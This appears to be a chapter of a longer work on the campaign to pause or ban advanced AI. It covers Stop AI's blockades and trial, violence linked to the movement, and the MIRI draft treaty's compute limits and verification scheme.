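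PauseAI is wary of general anti-AI feeling, which it fears could turn violent, but it organised the London march of February 2026 with groups concerned about present harms. It has also run a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which uses unemployment to start conversations about extinction. PauseAI US has worked similarly with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members mostly worry about digital copies of themselves, according to Manifund's *PauseAI US 2025 through Q2*.

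Team Human's supporters have equally mixed motives. One creator signed because AI models had hacked a company, another to protect the environment, and a third to fight misinformation. A slowdown would address the first concern more directly than the other two, because existing models can produce misinformation and use a lot of electricity.

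## Stop AI's blockades, hunger strikes and trials, from 2024

Stop AI began in 2024 as a breakaway from PauseAI. Its founders were Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, whom Holly Elmore expelled for wanting to use civil disobedience. Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student, moved from Seattle to the San Francisco Bay Area to start the group. Reichstadter, who is 18 years older, left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign.

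Reichstadter had protested this way before. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), he went on hunger strike over climate change for two weeks in April 2022, outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County. That June, after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, he stayed on top of a bridge in Washington for 28 hours.

Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban smarter-than-human AI, which it calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), to prevent human extinction, mass job loss and other harms. Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, quotes the group's interim leader, Matthew Hall, asking instead for a permanent global ban on superintelligence. A government would have to choose between the two bans, because today's systems already outperform most people at many intellectual tasks but are not superintelligent.

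In KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, Kirchner argued that the ban should be permanent because nobody can prove that something smarter than people will stay safe forever. Nobody can prove that about any technology, so no amount of alignment research would meet his condition. The worry about jobs also supports a permanent ban, since an AGI that did exactly what its owners wanted could still put people out of work. Yudkowsky's proposed shutdown, by contrast, implies an end once researchers know how to align a superhuman AI.

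### How arrests were meant to create pressure

Before a blockade in October 2024, Stop AI claimed in a press release that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly blocking the entrances of AI companies' offices and data centres. One of the organisers made a weaker claim in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), that a small group could be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw attention to its recklessness, but many other communities would then have to act together to restrict AI.

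The modest version is much more plausible, because OpenAI's staff can work from home, its models train in distant data centres, and a handful of people can block a door only until the police remove them. Direct obstruction would need thousands of people willing to keep coming back.

Stop AI intended its trials to matter more than the delays its blockades caused. The defendants did not deny blocking the doors, and they told KQED that they were taking minor charges to court to publicise their cause. A trial would let them question AI executives under oath and ask ordinary jurors to judge the risk of extinction. Some organisers also hoped, unrealistically, that an acquittal would leave them free to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances. A jury's acquittal sets no binding precedent, and OpenAI could still have sued the protesters or asked the police to remove them.

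### The blockades of OpenAI

Stop AI lists three actions in San Francisco in autumn 2024. On 12 September its members blocked the road outside an OpenAI office on Third Street, and on 24 September and 21 October they blocked the entrance to another office on Florida Street. Kirchner and Reichstadter were due to stand trial for these protests in January 2025, but the trial did not take place then, and the group kept protesting.

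On 22 February 2025, Reichstadter put a steel chain through the handles of the front doors at OpenAI's headquarters and locked it. He then sat down in front of the doors with others, including Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years. OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors* (2026), officers told the protesters that they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

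The protest took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. This made it safer for everyone, but the blockade could hardly have slowed OpenAI's work. Reichstadter nevertheless told the crowd that they had a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives, the argument they planned to make in court.

### Hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge that AI threatened human existence, and call for an end to its development. Amodei did not respond. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, saying his body was starting to shut down.

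Two other men, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. They asked Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, and Sheremet later stopped too, without getting the promise. According to the magazine Dazed, several AI researchers came to talk to them, though many more people walked past looking at the ground.

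The London demand was the better one. Reichstadter was asking Amodei to call for an end to his own company's main activity, while Hassabis could have promised, without giving up any advantage, to stop if everyone else did. His promise might also have made it easier for a rival to say the same. No leading lab had made such an offer during the pause debate of 2023. Even a refusal would have been informative, because a company that won't stop even if all its competitors do can't blame the race for continuing.

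### What the necessity defence requires

The necessity defence is the legal claim that a crime was justified because it prevented a greater and imminent harm. The usual example is a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin to avoid freezing. In California, the defendant has to prove that each of six things is more likely true than not. If a judge sees too little evidence for any one of them, the judge can refuse to let the jury consider the defence.

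| What the defendant must prove | How it applies to the blockade of OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The defendant acted in an emergency, to prevent serious harm | Extinction is serious enough, but the protesters expected it in years |
| There was no adequate legal alternative | They could lobby, sue, or protest a few feet away on the sidewalk |
| The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided | Easy to argue, since locking a closed office is trivial compared with extinction |
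| The defendant really believed the act was necessary | Their willingness to go to jail supports this |
| A reasonable person would have believed it too | Experts can testify to the danger, but much less easily that a blockade would prevent it |
| The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency | No obstacle, because the protesters were not building AI |

The first two requirements are the hardest to meet for a predicted harm. In November 2025, Kaufmyn said that she and the other defendants believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. On that timeline, they had at least some time to try persuading legislators. A danger only a few days away would have been a real emergency, but chaining the doors of an empty office would not have ended it.

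Their best reply is that a disaster can become unavoidable long before it happens. Reichstadter compared the AI companies to people pushing everyone towards a cliff without knowing how close the edge is. If an AI system might escape human control at some unknown point, and nobody could regain control afterwards, waiting until people are about to die means waiting too long. This is a reasonable moral argument for acting early, but it also supports lawful action, and it doesn't show that a blockade would work.

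Another reason courts insist on an immediate threat is that people also sincerely predict catastrophe from climate change, nuclear weapons and many other things, and without this requirement each of them could ask a jury to overrule the legislature. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters had disrupted a tax office in Arizona over American involvement in El Salvador. The federal appeals court held that necessity can never excuse breaking a law that is not the target of the protest. It reasoned that such protests are unlikely to stop the harm and that people can always appeal to Congress. The decision doesn't bind California's state courts, but most of its reasoning applies to a trespass at OpenAI.

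Protesters do occasionally win after arguing necessity. *L3Harris Protesters Found Innocent of Law-Breaking*, an account by the anti-war group World BEYOND War, describes people who protested at the weapons maker L3Harris against the killing of Palestinian civilians. The judge reduced the criminal charges to civil ones, heard the defence, and ruled in one sentence that the protesters were not responsible. The judge gave no reasons, so the case doesn't show that they won because of necessity. They were also trying to stop killing that was already under way, whereas Stop AI had to rely on a forecast of harm.

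### The Altman subpoena and Kaufmyn's trial

The defence wanted Sam Altman to testify, as he had once described the worst outcome of AI as "lights out for all of us". In November 2025 an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office climbed onto a theatre stage where Altman was speaking and handed him a subpoena. The office said it had already tried to serve him at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's website, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*.

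Altman's lawyers asked the court to cancel his subpoena. A judge left the decision to whoever would preside over the trial, and the court cancelled the subpoena in December. Altman's evidence might have helped show that the protesters' fear was reasonable, but it could hardly have shown that extinction was imminent or that they had no lawful way to oppose him.

The trial started in 2026, after several postponements, with Kaufmyn as the only defendant. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue necessity. Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed that defence and less otherwise. Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, testified for her as an expert.

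On 9 June the San Francisco District Attorney announced that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. The law behind the last charge covers unlawful assemblies as well as riots, so the verdict doesn't mean that anybody rioted. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* does not say whether the judge, Michael Begert, let the jury consider the necessity defence, so it is unclear whether the jurors rejected it. Kaufmyn was surprised that they convicted her after hearing Russell.

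Begert later dismissed the first count because of what Mishaan called First Amendment issues. The law exempts constitutionally protected activity. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and to fines and fees she could work off with 128 hours of community service. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, an order Mishaan planned to challenge. Kaufmyn could have received up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days.

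The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters could "endanger public safety as a means to an end". That description is overblown for a case about a chained door at a closed office, and the judge seems to have thought the offence fairly minor, given the sentence imposed. But the verdict undermined Stop AI's hope that a jury would endorse its cause, and it gave the group no legal protection for further blockades.

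The trial itself brought Stop AI little publicity. About 20 supporters attended the press conference beforehand, and Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came in response to the group's press release. Kaufmyn's jailing drew more attention. In August, Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* broadcast her call from the San Francisco County Jail to a national audience. She spoke about AI killing everyone, as well as surveillance, unemployment, suicides and the war in Gaza. Democracy Now! introduced her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI development, although Reichstadter had already been in jail awaiting trial.

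Police had arrested Reichstadter again in December 2025 for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI. He had announced the protest online the day before. The jail initially held him without bond, but he was free by the time of Kaufmyn's trial and spoke at the press conference. Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, and neither founder had faced a jury there when Begert sentenced her.

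The verdict came more than 15 months after the blockade, which made the court case a very slow way to apply pressure for people who thought humanity might have one to three years left. After the sentence, Kaufmyn said the group was shifting its focus from AI executives to the city's legislators, which brought its strategy closer to PauseAI's.

Other protesters continued to target OpenAI. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, reported that 13 students were arrested after occupying the company's Washington office for two hours on 10 August.

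### Kirchner's disappearance

In November 2025, during an argument about Stop AI's direction, Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall and reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. The group expelled him. Its members feared what he might do next and warned both OpenAI and the police.

On 21 November, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay inside. According to Goldman, callers had told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several of the offices and "murder people". Kirchner also missed a court hearing on the blockade charges that day, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. The next day, Stop AI wrote publicly that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies, and that its members still cared about him. Kirchner had posted that he was no longer part of the group.

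No attack took place. Kirchner, who was 27, disappeared and was still missing in July 2026. No court has tested the allegations against him. At the press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn asked him on camera to get in touch, saying the group was worried about him.

By April 2026, Stop AI had five joint leaders and said it had removed both founders in 2025. The break with Reichstadter may not have been complete, since he appeared with the group at Kaufmyn's press conference and Gazetteer SF still described him as affiliated with it.

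### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to smash the glass doors with a chair. Prosecutors say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses, and told security guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. He also had a manifesto that warned of human extinction by AI, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026).

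Two days after the attack, police arrested two more people over gunfire near Altman's property, but it was unclear whether the shooting had anything to do with him.

Moreno-Gama faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device (Bloomberg, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026). On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he has a history of autism and mental illness. She accused prosecutors of inflating a vandalism case to please a billionaire (Bloomberg, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*).

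On 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which means treatment instead of prosecution. Ward said afterwards that the defence was not seeking diversion for now and that Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis during the alleged attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial.

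His known links to the campaign groups are slight. In one message on PauseAI's public chat server, in December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI says he joined its public forum some months before the attack, introduced himself, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped using the forum. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

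### Whether warnings of extinction lead to violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who blamed apocalyptic rhetoric after the attack, gave Goldman two examples: Yudkowsky's insistence that extinction is near, and a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to recognise how little time is left, "raising the stakes about doom" without advocating violence. Weiss-Blatt saw the lockdown at OpenAI as a warning that the movement had ignored.

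Mauro Lubrano warned against confusing campaigners for a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He cited the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century, as an example of how ignored concerns can feed extremism. In his account, they turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about what technology was doing to their lives, though they did not oppose technology itself.

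Stop AI responds that peaceful protest makes violence less likely. Valerie Sizemore, one of its leaders, said some members were anxious about being linked to the attack, but she thought the attack made their work more important because the work gave people "something other than violence to do".

Weiss-Blatt is probably right that ideas influenced the choice of target, if the prosecutors' account of the manifesto and the list of names is accurate. The defence's account of psychosis doesn't rule this out, because an illness might explain why a man became violent and his reading might still explain why he went to Altman's house. But one alleged attacker among the huge number of people who have heard these warnings is little evidence of how often they cause violence. Some of the warnings also come from people who aren't campaigners. Altman himself signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and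 Kaufmyn quoted him to justify blocking his doors. If the danger is real, keeping quiet about it could lead to far more deaths than the occasional attack.

Some ways of describing the danger are more likely to encourage violence than others, however. Stop AI told Quartz that its protests were meant to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone". At the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, the AI researcher David Krueger, who had proposed the one-sentence statement of 2023, said that AI companies had put a gun to everyone's head, though he called for nonviolent action. Most people think it is permissible to use force against someone who is trying to murder their family. A group that talks this way, and tells a court that the emergency excuses breaking the law, is arguing from self-defence while asking its followers not to use the force that self-defence usually permits. Describing the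 danger as a 10% risk of extinction doesn't invite the same conclusion about force.

The evidence for Sizemore's view is mixed too. Stop AI's ban on violent talk kept Moreno-Gama off its forum, but there is no sign that it changed his mind. Kirchner had helped found a nonviolent group and, if the allegations are true, turned to violence anyway. But his fellow activists knew him well enough to see that something was wrong, and they raised the alarm. An angry person who belonged to no group might have had no one close enough to notice.

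Rules against violence would be more persuasive with an argument that holds even for someone who believes the worst forecasts. One such argument is that killing an executive would not stop AI development, because the company would appoint a successor and its rivals would carry on. The killing would also make a moratorium harder to win, because politicians would not want to be seen giving in to terrorism. Yudkowsky uses similar reasoning when he says that only governments enforcing a treaty should use force.

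## Proposals to ban superintelligence by treaty, from 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. A month later, researchers at MIRI, the organisation Yudkowsky founded, published the text of an international agreement that could put such a ban into effect.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

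The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

The 2023 letter asked developers to immediately stop training larger models for at least six months. The 2025 statement has no end date, so the ban can't run out before anyone has solved the problem. But it also doesn't stop any particular training run, so a company could sign it and keep training larger models on the grounds that none of them was superintelligent yet. That is a serious gap if, as Yudkowsky argued, nobody can tell in advance which run will produce superintelligence.

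The proposal doesn't specify who decides whether either condition has been met. A few prominent sceptics could deny for decades that scientists had reached a consensus, and AI companies could announce one early. The first condition also requires scientists to agree that development "will" be safe, which they might not do even if they agreed that a safe method exists, because they could doubt that a company in a race would use it. A similar later declaration, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, says "can be done" instead, so it doesn't require scientists to agree that companies would use the safe method.

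The second condition would keep the ban in place if people didn't want superintelligence, even if it were safe. This addresses the complaint that AI companies are imposing a risk on billions of people without asking them. The condition doesn't specify which public has to agree, and a majority in the United States might want superintelligence when a majority in India did not.

The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, the former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The AI Safety Newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about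 AI safety. The total number of signatures is unclear, because in mid-2026 the statement's website showed 71,390 while a list of open letters from the Future of Life Institute showed 134,015.

Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description is fair if developers can meet the conditions, but otherwise the effect is an indefinite ban.

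Alongside the statement, the institute published a poll of Americans in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarised the poll by saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure includes everyone except the 5% who supported the present, unregulated state of development. The 64% result is more relevant, because people can dislike the lack of regulation without opposing superintelligence.

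### Who would run the agreement, and what it would forbid

The draft by Scher and colleagues covers what the statement leaves out. An earlier version on the book's website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave more of the work to a central international authority, while the November text leaves most of the checking to the United States and China.

Those two countries would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others and could act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and adjust the technical rules, and either country could veto its decisions. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, so Scher and colleagues suggest using the arrangement Taiwan already has for nuclear material, under which it accepts international inspections without being a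 party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The central limits are on computation:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Other training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in a registered, monitored facility |

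For a training run that needs approval, the developer would have to hand over its code, give supervised access to its data, and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing before training started. Chinese officials would therefore read American companies' training code, and vice versa. Scher and colleagues concede that this could leak sensitive information and that the agreement as a whole would give up America's lead in AI.

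The proposal limits training computation as a second choice to limiting what a model can do, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The main limit is deliberately below the computation used for the leading models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), to leave a margin for better algorithms. People could keep using those models, and the treaty's technical body could allow training runs above the limit for self-driving cars, medicine or safety tests.

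The separate limit on further training exists because anyone can download the weights of many powerful models. Governments can't recall those models, but they can try to stop people from improving them much.

### How far an unregistered cluster could get

A group of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is the largest an owner could keep without registering it. To see how long it would take to reach the banned amount of training, Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak is about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that they achieve half of that peak. Together they perform:

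16 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second

The time to reach the limit is then:

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

The same cluster would take 7.3 days to pass 10²² FLOP, the point at which approval becomes compulsory. So a hobbyist is unlikely to break the rules by accident, and training a forbidden model from scratch would take a long time.

The limit on further training is a tenth as high, so the cluster would reach it in 73 days. A group with half a million dollars could therefore download a powerful model and illegally retrain it on chips it never had to register.

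A violator could also spread training over many small clusters. A hundred of them could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if sending data between them took no time. This would be illegal, because the draft treats chips that work together as one cluster even if they are far apart, but the definition doesn't make the clusters easier to find. In practice, the slow links between them would be a large obstacle, which is why the draft also bans research into better ways of training across scattered sites.

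### Finding the chips and checking their use

Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above the size limit and move it into a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they are. Officials would start with clusters of more than 10,000 H100s, which they could register on the first day, and then move on to smaller ones.

A very large data centre is hard to hide because satellites can see the building, its waste heat and its power lines. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a fast home charger for an electric car uses. To find clusters that small, officials would depend on sales records, informers and undercover operations. According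 to the draft's appendix, registration of the smallest clusters is expected to last into the second year, well past the 120-day deadline.

Smuggling has already made many chips hard to track. The researchers estimate that traders have smuggled between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. New chips are easier to track because TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes all the machines needed to print them.

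Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Today they can work inside the data centre, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They can also connect the chips with slow cables. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables make training impractical but still allow a chatbot to answer questions.

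Reliable remote checks, using chips that report their own use, don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the technology would take two to five years to develop, and engineers would then have to install it. There is also no proven way to make sure that a permitted model isn't helping with forbidden research. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell dangerous AI activity from harmless activity.

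As a crude fallback, the draft requires owners to switch off any group of chips whose use inspectors can't establish. This makes verification feasible with present technology, but it would idle some very expensive hardware, giving companies a strong reason to develop better verification methods.

Inspectors would have to be at data centres all the time, because one with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. But it would need about two months to match the largest run in Epoch AI's list, xAI's Grok 4, so governments would probably have time to react before anyone cheating in a known facility got far beyond existing models.

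### Better algorithms and the ban on research

Better algorithms would steadily weaken a fixed limit, as they would Yudkowsky's ceiling. The draft's two main thresholds are a factor of 100 apart. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, then after a little over four years (3⁴·² ≈ 100) a training run too small to require reporting could produce a model as capable as one the draft would forbid today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

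The technical body could respond by lowering the thresholds. In an emergency it could do so immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. The body would also test models from approved runs to measure how quickly algorithms were improving. If the thresholds kept falling, they would eventually cover home computers. The researchers doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

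The draft would therefore restrict the research itself. It covers better methods of training general-purpose AI, methods of training outside monitored facilities, and advances in AI chips and chip manufacturing. The technical body would class each topic as monitored or prohibited, and governments could not let anyone fund, publish or teach prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay unrestricted.

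Officials would check compliance by interviewing AI researchers, tracking where they worked, and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the leading models. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre set up in 1994 did with Soviet weapons scientists.

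The draft treaty's restrictions on research resemble Bill Joy's proposal to relinquish knowledge, but add an agency to enforce them. They are the part of the draft that most threatens scientific freedom. The researchers agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but point to a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. It is uncertain whether that law is constitutional. In 1979 the US government sued a magazine to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb and then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates free speech.

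Nuclear weapons research was also secret from the start, whereas the basic methods of AI are in textbooks. Encryption is a closer comparison, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent. The United States classed encryption software as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, but programs such as PGP spread around the world anyway. Scher and colleagues also hope that the research ban would do negligible harm outside AI. That seems optimistic for the limits on chipmaking, because some of the same processes produce chips for smartphones.

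The ban could still be useful if it only slowed progress. Most researchers want legal jobs and a chance to publish, which gives them a reason to comply. If the computation required fell by a third each year instead of two-thirds, unreported runs would take more than eleven years to catch up instead of four. The gravest risk is that a small group with ordinary computers succeeds with a completely different approach to AI. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would not be robust in that case.

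### Violations and countries that stay out

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Other members could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

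But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. Inspections are harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled theirs, because its council needs a three-quarters majority to stop one. They answer that each power would also use its own spies and satellites, and would receive all the information the technical body collected.

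The draft allows "Protective Actions" as a last resort. If there was credible evidence that someone was working towards superintelligence, any member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or attack its data centres. It would have to try milder measures first if there was time, publish its reasons, and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use these actions to take territory or change a government, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Enforcing the agreement against a superpower that cheated would therefore depend on the other superpower's willingness to attack it.

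Countries that stayed out would face the same threat, and members would refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries. This is a good incentive to join, because few countries can make advanced chips. The legal basis for force is as weak as it was for the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but most governments would not accept that a data centre amounts to an armed attack, and the promise not to retaliate binds only members.

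### What nuclear arms control does and doesn't teach

Many of these mechanisms have worked before. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with the help of about 1,400 cameras. A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a limit less open to dispute than a ban on "dangerous" tests would have been. Rivals can evidently accept numerical limits and foreign inspectors. As Scher and colleagues point out, this makes their plan look politically possible but doesn't prove that it would be effective.

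The comparison with START fails in several ways. A missile is easy to recognise, but a chip doing lawful work can be switched to forbidden training within hours. START also left both sides with thousands of warheads, so neither would have been defenceless if the other had cheated a little. A country that gave up advanced AI would have no such protection against cheating.

Arms control has also survived failures that a superintelligence ban might not. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and acquired nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Most people still consider the treaty a success, because far more countries could have built weapons than did. If a single superintelligence would be fatal, as MIRI believes, a ban with a similar record would not be enough.

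Governments have also tended to ban only what they could check. The test ban of 1963 left out underground explosions because they were too hard to detect. By that standard, the proposed limits on large training runs are realistic, but the proposed ban on research is not. START took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and many forecasters expect AI to be able to automate its own development in less time than that.

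### How a ban could end

When to end a ban depends on what governments want from it. Finke notes that they would have to agree on the reason for the restrictions as well as the restrictions themselves. They might fear AI that escapes human control, engineered pandemics, the failure of military deterrence, or unemployment. Reliable alignment would be a reason to resume development if governments mainly feared losing control of AI, but it could be a reason to keep the ban if they mainly feared each other's armies, since weapons are more useful when they obey their owners.

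Finke grades the possible conditions for relaxing an agreement on four qualities:

| Condition | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Has precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
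| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

He thinks tracking the real risk matters most, which favours progress in safety, but such progress is hard to turn into a test. In one experiment he describes, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

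Finke therefore proposes that the limits run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions. If the countries couldn't agree on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. But a country eager to resume could reject every condition, refuse the extension and wait for the limits to lapse.

The MIRI draft has the opposite default. It would last indefinitely unless both powers agreed to relax it. The commentary suggests conditions for relaxing it, including an alignment field with a record of success over several years, a consensus that its methods work, and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence carefully. The articles include none of these conditions, so in law the decision would be entirely political. A country that benefited from the freeze could keep it going after the danger had passed. Which default is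 better depends on whether a premature end or an unnecessary delay would do more harm, and people who think extinction is likely consider a premature end much worse.

The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke would let a country leave with four months' notice, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. Four months is the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must surrender or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking machines. This requirement might work for a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China complying.

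Sanctions have a similar limitation, because they punish a country after it has broken the rules, and it can keep training while the others argue. Finke assumes that a great power would obey mainly to protect its reputation. The alternative is a system of shared keys, in which chips might need regular approval from several governments to keep running, so any one of them could halt everyone's development. Scher and colleagues mention this as an optional addition, along with switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

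Shared keys would make an open breach almost pointless if the chips were secure, but present chips are not. The keys would also create a new danger. If hospitals and banks depended on the same chips, each government could threaten to turn them off during a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. Limiting the keys to training would reduce that danger, but would require technology for telling training from ordinary use, which inspectors still lack. Shared keys also would not stop a secret data centre whose owner had never installed the lock.

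### Whether the United States and China would join

Scher and colleagues accept that neither country was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would want to, and that a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. They also describe a gradual route, in which the two governments would first issue joint declarations and share information, then set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of large training runs, and then negotiate binding limits while testing ways to verify them.

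The United States and China took a small step in this direction in September 2026, when they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but only because President Donald Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The talks are meant for exchanging views, and neither side accepted any limit on development. Five days before the agreement, Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) had urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

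Analysts blamed mutual distrust in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. MIRI has compiled Chinese statements going back to 2017 as evidence that Beijing is willing to engage on global AI governance. But such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader. A better test would be whether China let American inspectors into a data centre, and the United States has not offered the equivalent either.

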